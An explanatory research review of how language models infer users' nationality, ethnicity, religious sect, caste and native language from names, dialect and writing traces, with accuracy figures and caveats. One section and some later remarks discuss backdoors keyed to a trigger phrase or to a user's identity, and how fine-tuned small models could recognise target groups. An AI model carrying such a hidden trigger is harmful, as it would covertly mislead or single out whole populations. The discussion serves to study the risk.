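# How accurately language models infer a user's nationality, affiliation or ethnicity from indirect cues

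## What does it mean for a language model to infer who a user is?

Attribute inference means guessing a personal characteristic of an author, such as home city, age or religion, from their writing. Human readers have long done this, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do it cheaply and from slight evidence. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) illustrated this in *Beyond Memorization* with an invented comment modelled on real Reddit posts. The writer complains about a "nasty intersection on my commute" where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". The comment names no city, but OpenAI's model GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers at some junctions make hook turns, which are right turns from the left-hand side of the road.

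The hook turn is an indirect cue, which is anything in a text that points to a person's identity without stating it. Names, dialect features and local prices can also be indirect cues, often in combination. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a writer who complains about traffic near the "Industrial Area roundabout", mentions Maghrib (the Muslim sunset prayer) and has paid 28 for snacks and karak, a spiced milk tea. Roundabouts and malls suggest the Gulf generally, while the Industrial Area, the karak and the price together point to Qatar.

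### Which attribute is the guess about?

Guessing that the commuter lives in Melbourne leaves open which passport they hold, where they were born and what language they grew up speaking. Citizenship is a legal tie to a state, and a person can have more than one. A person's country of residence can change, unlike their birthplace. Their native language is the one they learned first. Ethnicity is membership of a group with a shared ancestry or culture, and the categories differ from country to country. Political, religious and organisational affiliations are allegiances that a person can take up or drop. "Nationality" is the most ambiguous of these terms because it means citizenship in some contexts and ancestry in others.

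Many people are not citizens of the country where they were born. According to the UK Office for National Statistics (ONS) release *International migration, England and Wales* (2022), 10.0 million residents in the 2021 census had been born outside the UK, but only 5.9 million held a non-UK passport. Some 920,000 residents were born in India, while 369,000 held Indian passports. A system that correctly identified every Indian-born resident and inferred that they were Indian citizens would therefore be wrong about at least six in ten of them by the census's count, which records anyone with both a UK and a foreign passport under the UK. By contrast, more residents held Polish passports (760,000) than were born in Poland (743,000). ONS also counted 1.26 million residents with more than one passport, for whom no single citizenship is the right answer.

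Most studies measure a proxy, an easily recorded attribute that stands in for the one of interest. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Their survey asked for country of residence, but they sometimes describe what is inferred as "nationality". A Pakistani engineer living in Lagos would count as Nigerian in such data. Researchers who use African American Vernacular English, a dialect, as a cue for race have a similar problem, because not all of its speakers are Black and not all Black Americans speak it. Some studies do separate origin from residence. The prompt in *GraphProfiler* (2026) asks for birthplace or origin and for current residence, and Staab and colleagues labelled the two separately.

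What a model can infer also depends on the kind of cue. A remark about a local junction is evidence of where someone lives. A name is better evidence of ancestry, and traces of another language in someone's English suggest where they learned to speak. A high score on one attribute does not show that a model can infer the others accurately.

### Classifying, representing and acting

A model can "know" who a user is in three senses, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

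The simplest form of inference is classification on request. A researcher gives the model a text, asks who wrote it and checks the answer, as in the Melbourne example. The second form is representation. While the model handles an ordinary request, its activations (the internal numbers it computes as it processes text) may carry information about the user that nobody asked for. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. Finally, the model's answers may change. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) defines implicit personalization as a model inferring a user's background from implicit cues and tailoring its response to that inference. The definition requires the inference to cause the change, so a difference in answers is not enough by itself.

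A model's answers can vary with a cue to a user's group even when the model usually fails to name that group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to guess users' race. It identified 99.4% of Black users when the prompt stated their race, about 15% when the only cue was dialect, between 5% and 12% when it was a first name, and under 2% when it was an earlier conversation. Yet all of these cues affected the advice that models gave on health, pay and legal questions. This is partly because the cues also made the prompts easier or harder to read, and reading difficulty predicted Llama's answers independently of its guess about race.

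Probes raise a different problem, since a user's wording can reveal an attribute without any inference by the model. In 2024 Chen and colleagues trained probes that recovered a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of another Llama model, with scores of 0.94 to 0.98. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier using only the words and letter sequences in the user's messages, with no language model involved, scored 0.91 to 0.98. The probes' success therefore does not establish whether the model represented these attributes. Chen and colleagues also applied the probes after a prompt that asked the model about the user, so the results are weak evidence of what a model represents when it is not asked.

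A model may represent a user's identity internally without that representation having much effect on its answers. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a direction in the activations of three open-weight models that tracks how expert the user seems. Stating a user's race or gender shifted the activations along that direction but barely changed the reading level of the models' answers. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found that Mistral-7B's internal arrangement of demographic groups resembled the real differences between those groups in American opinion surveys. But replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved the model's predicted survey answers by less than 2% of its prediction error. Both studies mostly stated identities outright, which should be easier for a model to use than indirect cues.

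*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) looked at all three levels using real conversations, though with different models at different levels. Kimi K2.6, the strongest model tested, did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency. Probes on two smaller models generally did better than chance in some later layers, but their scores were low. Answers to 50 advice questions differed between the most distinct groups by two or three questions at most, and the conversation's topic predicted the answers much better than the user's identity did.

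### How to read a score

Suppose 100 people use a chatbot, 10 of them belong to some group, and a classifier is used to identify those 10.

| | Assigned to the group | Not assigned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Outsiders | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all 100 people the classifier gets right, which is 8 plus 81, or 89%. A program that never assigned anyone to the group would score 90%, so careful studies compare their results with this "majority baseline". On ethnicity, for example, Kimi scored 68.4, while always guessing the largest group would have scored 73.2.

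Recall is the share of members whom the classifier finds, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of outsiders whom it wrongly assigns to the group, 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of those assigned who belong to the group, 8 of 17, or 47%. So more than half of the people this classifier assigns to the group are outsiders, even though it wrongly assigns only one outsider in ten. Many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which here is 0.59. An F1 averaged across groups can hide low recall for one of them. Zaman and Garimella's model reached an F1 of 0.76 for gender, averaged over men and women in proportion to their numbers, but its recall for women was 0.50, meaning that it classified half of the women as men.

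Top-3 accuracy counts an answer as correct if any of the model's three best guesses is right. In Staab and colleagues' main test, which covered eight attributes, GPT-4 scored 85.5% on its first guess and 95.2% on its top three. Top-3 accuracy is useful for an investigator who can follow up several leads, but less informative about a system that has to act on one guess. On a question with only three possible answers, it is always 100%.

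The make-up of the test set matters as much as the choice of measure. In a balanced set every group has the same number of people, which stops a large group from dominating the result. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) used balanced samples of American voters and reported up to 84.7% accuracy for language models, against 68.2% for a standard statistical method that combines surnames with neighbourhood data. Real populations are seldom balanced, and precision depends on the base rate, the share of all users who belong to the group. If the classifier in the table were tested on 50 members and 50 outsiders, with the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision would rise from 47% to 89%.

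Dasanaike's language models worked zero-shot, meaning they received no examples and no training for the task. Dasanaike also fine-tuned small models, which means training them further on examples of the task, in this case the large models' answers. These too beat the statistical method. Zero-shot scores indicate what a model has learned from its general training, while fine-tuned scores are closer to the most that can be inferred from the text. But any trained classifier may learn the quirks of its own dataset. The word-and-letter classifier in *How High Is 0.6?* was trained on conversations written by one chatbot, and its scores fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 when it was tested on conversations written by another.

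### Who decides the right answer?

Each of these scores compares a guess with a "true" label, which may come from the person, an official record or someone else's judgement.

Self-report is the natural standard for ethnicity or religion, because these attributes depend largely on how people describe themselves. Zaman and Garimella relied on it, as did Neplenbroek and colleagues. But some people skip questions or do not fit the categories on offer, and Neplenbroek and colleagues left such users out when they trained their probes. Official records are larger and more uniform, but institutions collect them for their own purposes. Dasanaike took race from the voter files of Florida and North Carolina, where voters report their own race. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) cites an earlier nationality classifier that Lee and colleagues evaluated on data about Olympic athletes, who may compete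 for a country other than the one their family name comes from.

Annotators' guesses are the weakest of these standards. Staab and colleagues read 520 Reddit profiles, wrote down what they could infer about each author and rated their certainty from 1 to 5. They tested the models on the 1,066 of 1,184 labels with a certainty of at least 3, so GPT-4's 85.5% is its rate of agreement with careful human readers who felt fairly sure. The annotators had some extra information, including the names of the forums and, for hard cases, a search engine. But if a cue misleads both annotator and model, their shared mistake counts as a correct answer. Zaman and Garimella's model misplaced about half of the Pakistani users, often as American or British, partly because it associated fluent English with Americans. An annotator might well have done the same, and the error came to light only because the users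 had reported where they lived.

### Why a hidden trigger would depend on these guesses

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can run or modify it. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a simple case. The model learns to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but to agree with the user when the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes first. After training, if a user suggests that Quito is the capital of Peru, the model answers Lima unless the phrase is present. A working backdoor of this kind succeeds on nearly every prompt with the trigger and leaves accuracy on other prompts unchanged at about 88%, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it.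 Backdoors can also date from a model's original training. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, an openly released model with a deliberately harmless backdoor that switches its output from English to French when the input contains a short Latin phrase.

An identity-keyed backdoor is meant to activate only for users of a certain nationality, ethnicity or affiliation. Most users never state their citizenship or party, and a model running on a stranger's computer usually has only the conversation to go on. The backdoor would therefore have to rely on indirect cues instead of a fixed phrase, which is easy for a model to recognise and which few people will type by accident. Recall would determine what share of the target group the backdoor reached, and the false-positive rate would determine how many other people encountered the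 hidden behaviour and could notice it. If the target group were a small fraction of users, even a low false-positive rate could mean that most activations hit the wrong people. The model would also have to recognise the group during ordinary requests, without being asked who is writing. However, whoever planted the backdoor could train the model further, so the scores of ordinary models set no firm upper limit on what such a trigger could recognise.

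## How much does a name reveal about ethnicity and nationality?

Social scientists were guessing ethnicity from names long before language models existed. Many official and commercial records omit race, so researchers comparing outcomes across groups have to estimate it. Their standard method is the benchmark for language models, and its weaknesses explain much of the models' advantage.

### Surnames and neighbourhoods

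Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) combines two statistics from the US Census Bureau: the racial make-up of everyone with a given surname, and the racial make-up of a given area. Health researchers and political scientists use it widely, and the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted it for enforcing fair-lending law. Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, give the formula. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the method computes a score for each racial group r:

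score(r) = P(r | s) × P(r | g) ÷ P(r)

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, P(r | g) is the group's share of the area's residents, and P(r) is its share of the national population. The first two figures both reflect the group's national size, so dividing by P(r) avoids counting it twice. Dividing each group's score by the sum of all the scores turns the scores into probabilities.

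Suppose a group makes up 20% of a country, and half of the people with a certain surname belong to it. If someone with that surname lives in an area where the group makes up 10% of residents, the group's score is 0.5 × 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.25, and the score for everyone else is 0.5 × 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 0.56. The probability that the person belongs to the group is 0.25 ÷ 0.81, or 31%. In an area where the group makes up 60% of residents, the probability for the same surname is 86%.

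The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live, which is often false. Chinese, Korean, Japanese and Vietnamese Americans, whom the census counts together as Asian, tend to have different surnames and to live in different places. Because BISG gives weight to neighbourhood, it also often classifies Black people in mostly white areas as white. Dasanaike found that BISG's error rate among Black voters in North Carolina rose from about 40% in the poorest areas to over 65% in the richest. Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash showed no statistically significant trend of this kind.

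Rare surnames are another weakness. The Census Bureau's latest tables, released in April 2026, cover 156,620 surnames and, for the first time, 53,616 first names. They leave out names that occur fewer than 100 times, and about 10% of Americans have an unlisted surname. For these people, BISG relies on neighbourhood alone. In Florida and North Carolina, Dasanaike and Imai found that surnames are missing for 16 to 18% of Asian voters and 10 to 12% of Hispanic voters, compared with 6 to 11% of white voters.

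### Language models and American voters

Dasanaike's main test used 10,000 voters from each of the same two states, with 2,500 from each of four racial groups. Six language models received each voter's full name and county and had to choose one of the four groups. BISG received only the surname and county. The table shows the percentage of each group in Florida that each method classified correctly, followed by overall accuracy in both states. DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-4.7 are open-weight models.

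| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o | DeepSeek v3.2 | GLM-4.7 | BISG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.7 | 90.9 | 86.8 |
| Black | 81.7 | 72.2 | 61.4 | 59.3 | 48.8 |
| Hispanic | 92.3 | 91.6 | 92.6 | 90.3 | 88.8 |
| Asian | 72.8 | 61.6 | 62.4 | 57.3 | 48.5 |
| All, Florida | 83.8 | 78.5 | 76.2 | 74.5 | 68.2 |
| All, North Carolina | 83.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 | 77.9 | 68.9 |

Every method in the table correctly identified most of the white and Hispanic voters. The language models outperformed BISG mainly on Black and Asian voters, about half of whom BISG missed. The two smallest models did much worse than the others. GPT-4.1-mini scored 70.5% in Florida, and the open-weight GLM-4.7-Flash scored 62.3%, lower than BISG.

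First names account for much of the models' lead over BISG. Black and white Americans share many surnames, so a first name can be the only part of a name that separates them. Without first names, Gemini's accuracy in Florida fell from 83.8% to 76.0%, which halved its lead. DeepSeek fell to 67.7% and GLM-4.7 to 61.8%, so neither of these open-weight models beat BISG when given the same information. Removing the county but keeping the full name lowered Gemini's accuracy by only one percentage point, which matters for chatbots because a user may sign a message without giving an address. With only a surname, Gemini's accuracy was 69.7%.

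The gap between Gemini and BISG also depends on the sample. BISG's probabilities reflect the real racial mix of each county, so it tends to predict the larger groups, which lowers its accuracy on a sample with equal numbers from every group. County figures are also coarser than figures for census tracts, the much smaller areas that Dasanaike and Imai used.

Dasanaike's abstract compares 84.7% with 68.2%, but these scores come from different samples. Gemini scored 84.7% on a subsample of 300 Florida voters, and BISG scored 79.8% on the same voters, so the gap was 4.9 points rather than 16.5. Chance alone is unlikely to explain why BISG scored 79.8% on this subsample and 68.2% on the other sample, so the subsample probably contained more people who are easy to classify. The gap was similar in a test on 1,000 local elected officials, about 65% of them white. Given names and cities, Gemini scored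 90.4% and BISG 84.5%. A method that combined names with photographs of the officials scored 88.8%.

Gemini did about equally well in North Carolina, whose voter file is freely available online, and in Florida, which releases its file only on formal request. This is some evidence that the models had not memorised the voter files.

### Sects, castes and overlapping names

Lebanon's voter rolls record each person's religious sect, which makes them a useful test outside the United States. Dasanaike sampled 500 voters from each of seven sects, with names in Arabic script. Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

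| Correctly classified (%) | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek v3.2 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armenian Orthodox | 97.4 | 64.0 | 81.4 |
| Shia | 86.4 | 76.8 | 78.0 |
| Maronite | 77.0 | 62.0 | 66.8 |
| Sunni | 76.8 | 81.6 | 74.6 |
| Druze | 55.2 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Roman Orthodox | 45.2 | 10.6 | 19.2 |
| Roman Catholic | 12.2 | 10.8 | 8.0 |
| All | 64.3 | 44.5 | 47.7 |

Gemini's accuracy was therefore close to the overall score of 64.3% for very few of these groups. It recognised nearly all of the Armenian Orthodox voters but did slightly worse than chance on the Roman Catholics.

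Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, offer an explanation. They asked Gemini to list typical surnames for each sect, then combined the lists with local population figures to estimate the sect of almost every voter on the roll, about 3.7 million people. Lebanese families tend to marry within their sect, which keeps surnames tied to it, but the smaller Christian sects share Levantine Arabic ancestry and many surnames with their larger neighbours. Armenian surnames are distinctive, but they do not reveal a person's denomination. Of the voters whom the method gave about a 98% probability of being Armenian Orthodox, only 75% were. Most of the others were Armenian Catholics or Protestants. Dasanaike's seven-sect sample left out those two groups, so the 97.4% measures how well Gemini recognises Armenians.

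In India, the same category can be easy to identify in one state and hard in another. Dasanaike tested the models on 300 people from land records in Bihar and 300 elected village heads in Rajasthan. The models had to choose among four official categories: Scheduled Castes (historically disadvantaged Dalit communities), Scheduled Tribes (Indigenous communities), Other Backward Classes, and everyone else. Gemini scored 74.0% in Bihar and 57.0% in Rajasthan. In Bihar it identified 97.3% of people from Scheduled Castes, because many have well-known caste surnames such as Paswan or Dusadh. In Rajasthan, where names lack consistent caste markers, it identified 48.0%, and GLM-4.7 identified only 4.0%. Gemini did better on Scheduled Tribes in Rajasthan, where it identified 72.0%, than in Bihar, where it identified 58.7%.

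Gemini's best Indian result is less informative than it looks. It correctly classified 129 of 130 members of parliament in seats reserved for Scheduled Castes or Scheduled Tribes. But there were only two possible answers, and always choosing Scheduled Castes would have scored 64%, almost as high as DeepSeek's 65.4%. National politicians also have public biographies, so Gemini may have drawn on those as well as the names.

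Some groups are very hard to identify from names. Gemini classified 0.2% of a sample of Costa Rican voters as Indigenous, while the census figure is 2.4%. If the sample resembled the population, the model correctly identified at most about one in twelve Indigenous voters.

Unrelated groups can also share a surname. Chasalow and colleagues had Gemini list Chinese surnames as American officials spelled them around 1900, then checked the list against the full 1900 US census. About 81% of the people with a listed surname were not Asian, partly because spellings such as Fay, Law and Hay are also English, Scottish or German names. Gemini's list of Asian surnames for present-day Florida included Lee, but most Florida voters named Lee are white or Black.

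### Extra information, reasoning and fine-tuning

Adding facts about a person made little difference in Dasanaike's tests. On the 300 Florida voters, adding party registration raised Gemini's accuracy from 84.7% to 86.7%, or six more people classified correctly. Adding age gained one correct answer, and adding gender lost two. Replacing the county with a postal code made no difference, and neither did supplying all the available facts together. The wording of the prompt mattered more, with six versions scoring from 75.7% to 81.3% on a Florida subsample.

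Letting the models reason at length before answering had mixed effects. It raised Gemini's accuracy by 1.0 point in Florida and lowered it by 0.3 in North Carolina. Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model, gained 3.4 and 2.0 points, while the much larger Qwen 3 235B gained 2.0 in one state and lost 1.3 in the other. The larger, more expensive Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse than Flash in both states. These samples had only 300 people each, so differences of a point or two mean little. Still, the results suggest that the names themselves are the main limit on accuracy for American racial categories, and that better models may not add much. Better models may help more in Lebanon, where Gemini scored almost ten points higher than the older GPT-4o. All of these accuracy figures come from models available in January 2026. Chasalow and colleagues, writing in November, still used Gemini 3 Flash.

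Fine-tuning had a much larger effect on small models. Dasanaike trained three Qwen3 models on 1,200 Florida records that Gemini had labelled, then tested them on 300 others. For comparison, BISG's accuracy was 76.2%.

| Accuracy (%) | Florida, before | Florida, after | Lebanon, before | Lebanon, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.3 | 75.7 | 14.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 79.7 | 28.0 | 58.0 |
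| Qwen3-4B | 72.0 | 78.7 | 15.5 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.3 | – | 75.5 | – |

After training, the two larger models beat BISG and the smallest fell just short of it. The smallest model had originally scored 7.3%, far below what guessing among four groups should produce. It may have failed to answer in the required form, in which case training partly taught it how to respond, as well as which names go with which groups. In Lebanon, the models trained on 800 records and stayed well below Gemini, perhaps because their original training included less Arabic.

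These models can run on an ordinary computer, and about a thousand labelled names were enough to make them useful classifiers. An identity-keyed backdoor trained this way would have a harder task, because it would first have to find the user's own name in a conversation that may mention several people or none.

### Choosing among 99 nationalities

Nationality should be harder to infer than broad racial categories, if only because there are more possible answers. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (Inoshita, 2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on 7,534 names in Roman letters, with 99 nationalities to choose from. The model scored 75.9% zero-shot. Prompting it to review and correct its first answer raised this to 77.6%, the best result from six prompting methods, while prompting it to reason step by step lowered it to 70.9%. The best conventional model, a classifier trained on short letter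 sequences from 60,277 labelled names, scored 48.1%.

Some of the language model's errors are hardly errors. Its three most common mistakes were to call English people British (67 cases), Tamils Indian (60) and Welsh people British (46). The test treats these as separate nationalities, although an English person is normally also British and many Tamils are Indian. These 173 cases make up 9% of the model's wrong answers.

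When the language model got the nationality wrong, it still chose the right region 43% of the time (788 of 1,831 errors), compared with 41% for XLM-RoBERTa, one of the conventional models. The language model made far fewer errors, but they were hardly any closer to the right answer. Inoshita argues that it tends to make "near-miss" errors, naming the wrong country but the right part of the world, and reports that it chose the right region in 86.2% of cases even when the nationality was wrong. But that figure includes all the names for which the nationality was right.

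### Knowing the name or knowing the person

The test names come from Park's *name2nat* dataset, which uses the titles of biographies on English Wikipedia and takes each person's nationality from the categories at the bottom of the page. Everyone in the test was therefore notable enough to have a Wikipedia article, and language models are usually trained on Wikipedia. A model may answer correctly because it has learned where a name is common, or only because its training data included text about that person.

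Inoshita's second paper, *Who Does This Name Remind You of?*, deliberately uses such memories. GPT-4.1-mini first listed real people with the same or a similar name, and the most common nationality among them became the answer. For the 17 to 18% of names where it listed nobody, it guessed the nationality directly. With this method, accuracy rose to 81.7%.

Some of the examples are hard to explain unless the model remembered the individual. When it judged the name Santokh Singh Matharu directly, it answered Indian, but after recalling people it correctly answered Kenyan. It also correctly changed its answer for Carina Damm from German to Brazilian. Nothing in either name points to Kenya or Brazil. Recall could also mislead the model, which changed its answer to French for Riad Hammadou, an Algerian, apparently because the people it recalled were French.

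Neither paper measures how much of the accuracy depends on fame, for example by testing private individuals from the same countries. The scores of 76 to 82% are therefore probably higher than they would be for ordinary chatbot users. Dasanaike's tests on voters, most of whom are presumably not public figures, are a better guide to what names alone reveal, but they covered race, not nationality.

Memory may also help explain why zero-shot accuracy fell from 75.9% to 71.5% when Inoshita asked for one of 14 world regions instead of one of 99 nationalities. The region question should be easier, since anyone who knows a person's nationality can work out the region. Converting the model's own nationality answers into regions would have given 86.2%. The paper suggests that the nationality score was already so high that it left little room for improvement, but that could explain a small rise, not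 a fall.

One possible reason is that the model defined the regions differently from the study. The study puts Egyptians in the same region as Iraqis, for example, but a model might reasonably have answered Africa for an Egyptian name. The conventional models could learn the study's regions from their training data, and their scores rose as expected, from 48.1% to 68.2% for the letter-sequence classifier. A question about regions may also lead the model to use a name's linguistic origin, while a question about nationality leads it to recall particular people. The recall method's results support this explanation, since it raised accuracy on regions by 10.6 points over the best direct prompt, to 85.7%, but accuracy on nationalities by only 4.1 points. Neither paper tests these explanations, which could both be true.

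### Migration and marriage

Even a model that knew every naming custom would make mistakes about nationality. Names such as Lee are common in Korea, China and English-speaking countries. Neighbouring countries with a common language, such as Argentina and Uruguay, have much the same names, and Inoshita's model classified 29 Uruguayans as Argentine. Empires and migration have also spread names far from where they began. The model classified 24 Jamaicans as American and a Cameroonian named Francis Zé as French.

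Migration weakens names less as evidence of ancestry than as evidence of nationality. "Indian" was a wrong answer for Santokh Singh Matharu only because the question was about nationality. A backdoor that used names to target one country's citizens would therefore also affect people of the same descent elsewhere, and miss citizens whose families came from other places.

Surnames remain informative for generations where people marry within their community, as in Lebanon. When people marry outside it, a surname may reflect only one side of a person's family, or a spouse's family if they changed their name. Inoshita lists international marriage among the reasons perfect accuracy is impossible, but none of these studies measures how many errors it causes.

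## Can a model tell a writer's native language from their English?

Language models can identify a writer's native language very well from student essays in English, but much less well once someone has polished the English. The task is called native language identification, and it works because people who write English as a second language tend to carry over habits from their first. Linguists use it to study how people learn languages, and forensic investigators use it to narrow down who wrote an anonymous text.

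### Traces of a first language

Some traces of a writer's native language are mistakes. Chinese has no articles, so Chinese speakers often leave out "a" and "the", as in "could serve as path for people". A Spanish speaker may write "related with reality" because Spanish uses *con* ("with") in that phrase. "Is important understand" follows the Italian *È importante capire* word for word. These examples come from exam essays that Zhang and Salle gave to GPT-4 in *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models* (2023). They asked it to name the writer's native language and explain its choice.

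Correct English can also contain traces of a writer's native language. Uluslu and Schneider (2025), in *Investigating Linguistic Abilities of LLMs for Native Language Identification*, note that German speakers use "there is" more often than French, Italian or Spanish speakers do. German speakers also favour the impersonal "one", which corresponds to the German *man*, as in *man kann sagen* ("one can say").

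A model's explanation of its guess can be wrong even when the guess is right. GPT-4 attributed the typing error "my fist job" to the Spanish habit of putting adjectives after nouns. But in the Spanish phrase it cited, *mi primer trabajo*, the adjective comes before the noun, as in English.

### Student essays

The standard test is TOEFL11, a collection of English exam essays, averaging 348 words, by native speakers of 11 languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Telugu and Turkish. Zhang and Salle tested GPT-4 on the 1,100 essays in its test set, 100 per language, so random guessing would be right 9.1% of the time. GPT-4 was right 91.7% of the time without being shown any labeled examples. The previous record was 89.0%, from a system that fine-tuned a separate copy of the older model GPT-2 for each language. GPT-4 most often confused Hindi with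 Telugu, both Indian languages, and mixed up Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

Small open-weight models did far worse until they were trained for the task. *Leveraging Open-Source Large Language Models for Native Language Identification* (Ng and Markov, 2024) tested five of them on TOEFL11 and on a subset of the International Corpus of Learner English (ICLE). The ICLE subset covers seven native languages and has longer essays by more advanced learners. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

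| | TOEFL11, zero-shot | TOEFL11, no list of languages | TOEFL11, fine-tuned | ICLE, zero-shot | ICLE, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.7 | 86.7 | – | 95.5 | – |
| LLaMA-3 (8B) | 56.8 | 56.4 | 85.3 | 75.8 | 78.5 |
| Mistral (7B) | 35.6 | 24.2 | 89.8 | 53.1 | 83.2 |
| LLaMA-2 (7B) | 29.2 | 22.1 | 78.7 | 29.2 | 42.9 |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 18.2 | 21.6 | 65.6 | 33.6 | 51.4 |
| Gemma (7B) | 13.6 | 7.0 | 90.3 | 28.2 | 96.6 |

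Fine-tuning took Gemma from the worst score to the best. Before fine-tuning, it answered "French" for most essays, so its 13.6% score is a poor guide to what it could learn to recognise. The fine-tuned scores are the relevant ones for a backdoor triggered by a user's identity.

Most models did worse when the prompt did not list the possible languages. GPT-4 identified 55 fewer essays correctly, a drop of five points. It named a language outside the 11 only 22 times, so those answers cannot account for the whole drop, and the shorter prompt may also have lowered its accuracy. GPT-3.5, an older model, mistook 126 writers for native English speakers, 97 of whom were Hindi or Telugu speakers.

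Even in the tests without a list, every essay came from a speaker of one of 11 languages, none of them English, so these scores do not measure how often a model would mistake a Polish speaker, or a native English speaker with careless grammar, for a speaker of one of those 11.

### Had the models already seen the essays?

Ng and Markov worried that GPT-4 did so well because the essays were in its training data. They suspected the same of LLaMA-3, which scored unusually well on ICLE without training and gained only 2.7 points with it. Zhang and Salle had thought this unlikely for TOEFL11 because, as far as they knew, its essays were not publicly available.

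*Multilingual Native Language Identification with Large Language Models* (Goswami, Zampieri and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 scored 83% zero-shot on TOEFL11 but 39% on another set of English exam scripts. The researchers took this gap as a sign that GPT-4 had seen TOEFL11 before. But a conventional classifier they trained from scratch, which could not have seen the test essays, also fell from 84% to 47%. The second set has 16 native languages and far fewer texts to train on, so it may simply be harder.

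Newer data give a better answer. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 models on two datasets that were not public when Meta released the models. They also changed the method. Instead of asking the model for an answer, they put a statement before each essay, such as "An English learner whose first language is Spanish wrote the following text". They then added up the log-probabilities that the model assigned to the essay's tokens, the words and word fragments that models process:

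score(L) = Σ log P(token | statement naming language L, all earlier tokens)

The researchers scored each candidate language using the probability the model gave the text after a statement naming that language, then chose the language with the highest score. For example, if the model gives "related with reality" a higher probability after a statement naming Spanish than after one naming German, the phrase raises the score for Spanish relative to German.

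With this method, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 96.0% on nine of the TOEFL11 languages. On the newer datasets, where it could not have relied on memorised essays, it scored 92.0% for 450 English essays by native speakers of the same nine languages and 84.1% for transcripts of English speech by native speakers of six languages.

When Uluslu and colleagues asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama directly for a writer's native language, it was only about half as accurate as when they scored the essays. Small models have evidently learned more about learner English than their answers reflect, and fine-tuning may make use of it. But the scoring method names each candidate language, so it does not show that a model infers a user's native language when nobody mentions one.

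### Grammar or subject matter?

English learners often write about their own countries, so a model can guess their native language from the content instead of the grammar. In *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition*, Uluslu, Kew and colleagues (2025) added misleading endings to essays by French, German, Italian and Spanish speakers and told the models to ignore them. Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 of 96.5% without these endings. Adding a name and address from the wrong country lowered it to 24.6%, about the same as random guessing. Adding a stereotyped remark, such as one about drinking espresso at the bar, lowered it to 31.0%. Automatically removing names and places fixed the first drop but not the second.

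Uluslu and Schneider tested grammar more directly by replacing most content words with their parts of speech, so that "make products seem much better!" became "make N seem much J !". On essays by native speakers of the same four languages, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 55.2%. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 89.2% after fine-tuning on the masked text, and 90.3% on essays from ICLE, which it had not trained on. Sentence structure alone can therefore reveal a good deal about a writer's native language, at least to a model fine-tuned for the task.

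A backdoor could use both kinds of evidence. Subject matter is riskier, because a foreigner writing about a holiday in Italy may also mention espresso.

### What AI editing removes

Many people now ask a chatbot to correct their English. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (Uluslu, Gales and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people and software edited the same 450 learner essays to different degrees. Two models then chose each writer's native language from nine languages and "other". The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

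| Version of the essay | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.9 | 75.6 |
| Minimal corrections by human experts | 85.1 | 65.6 |
| Minimal corrections by software | 84.2 | 65.8 |
| Grammar corrected freely by GPT-4o-mini | 64.9 | 44.0 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 28.7 | 25.3 |

One Hindi speaker wrote that every learner "searches the way how to learn english". The minimal correction changed this to "searches for the way to learn English", which keeps the original sentence structure, possibly one carried over from Hindi. The full rewrite changed it to "seeks ways to improve their skills". GPT-4o identified the writer as a Hindi speaker from every version except the full rewrite, for which it answered Chinese.

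When the traces were gone, GPT-4o tended to answer Spanish and Qwen tended to answer Chinese. A backdoor aimed at speakers of the language a model defaults to could therefore activate for many other people whose text an AI system had rewritten. GPT-4o also remained overconfident on the rewritten essays, giving its chosen answer an average probability of 56%, about twice its accuracy.

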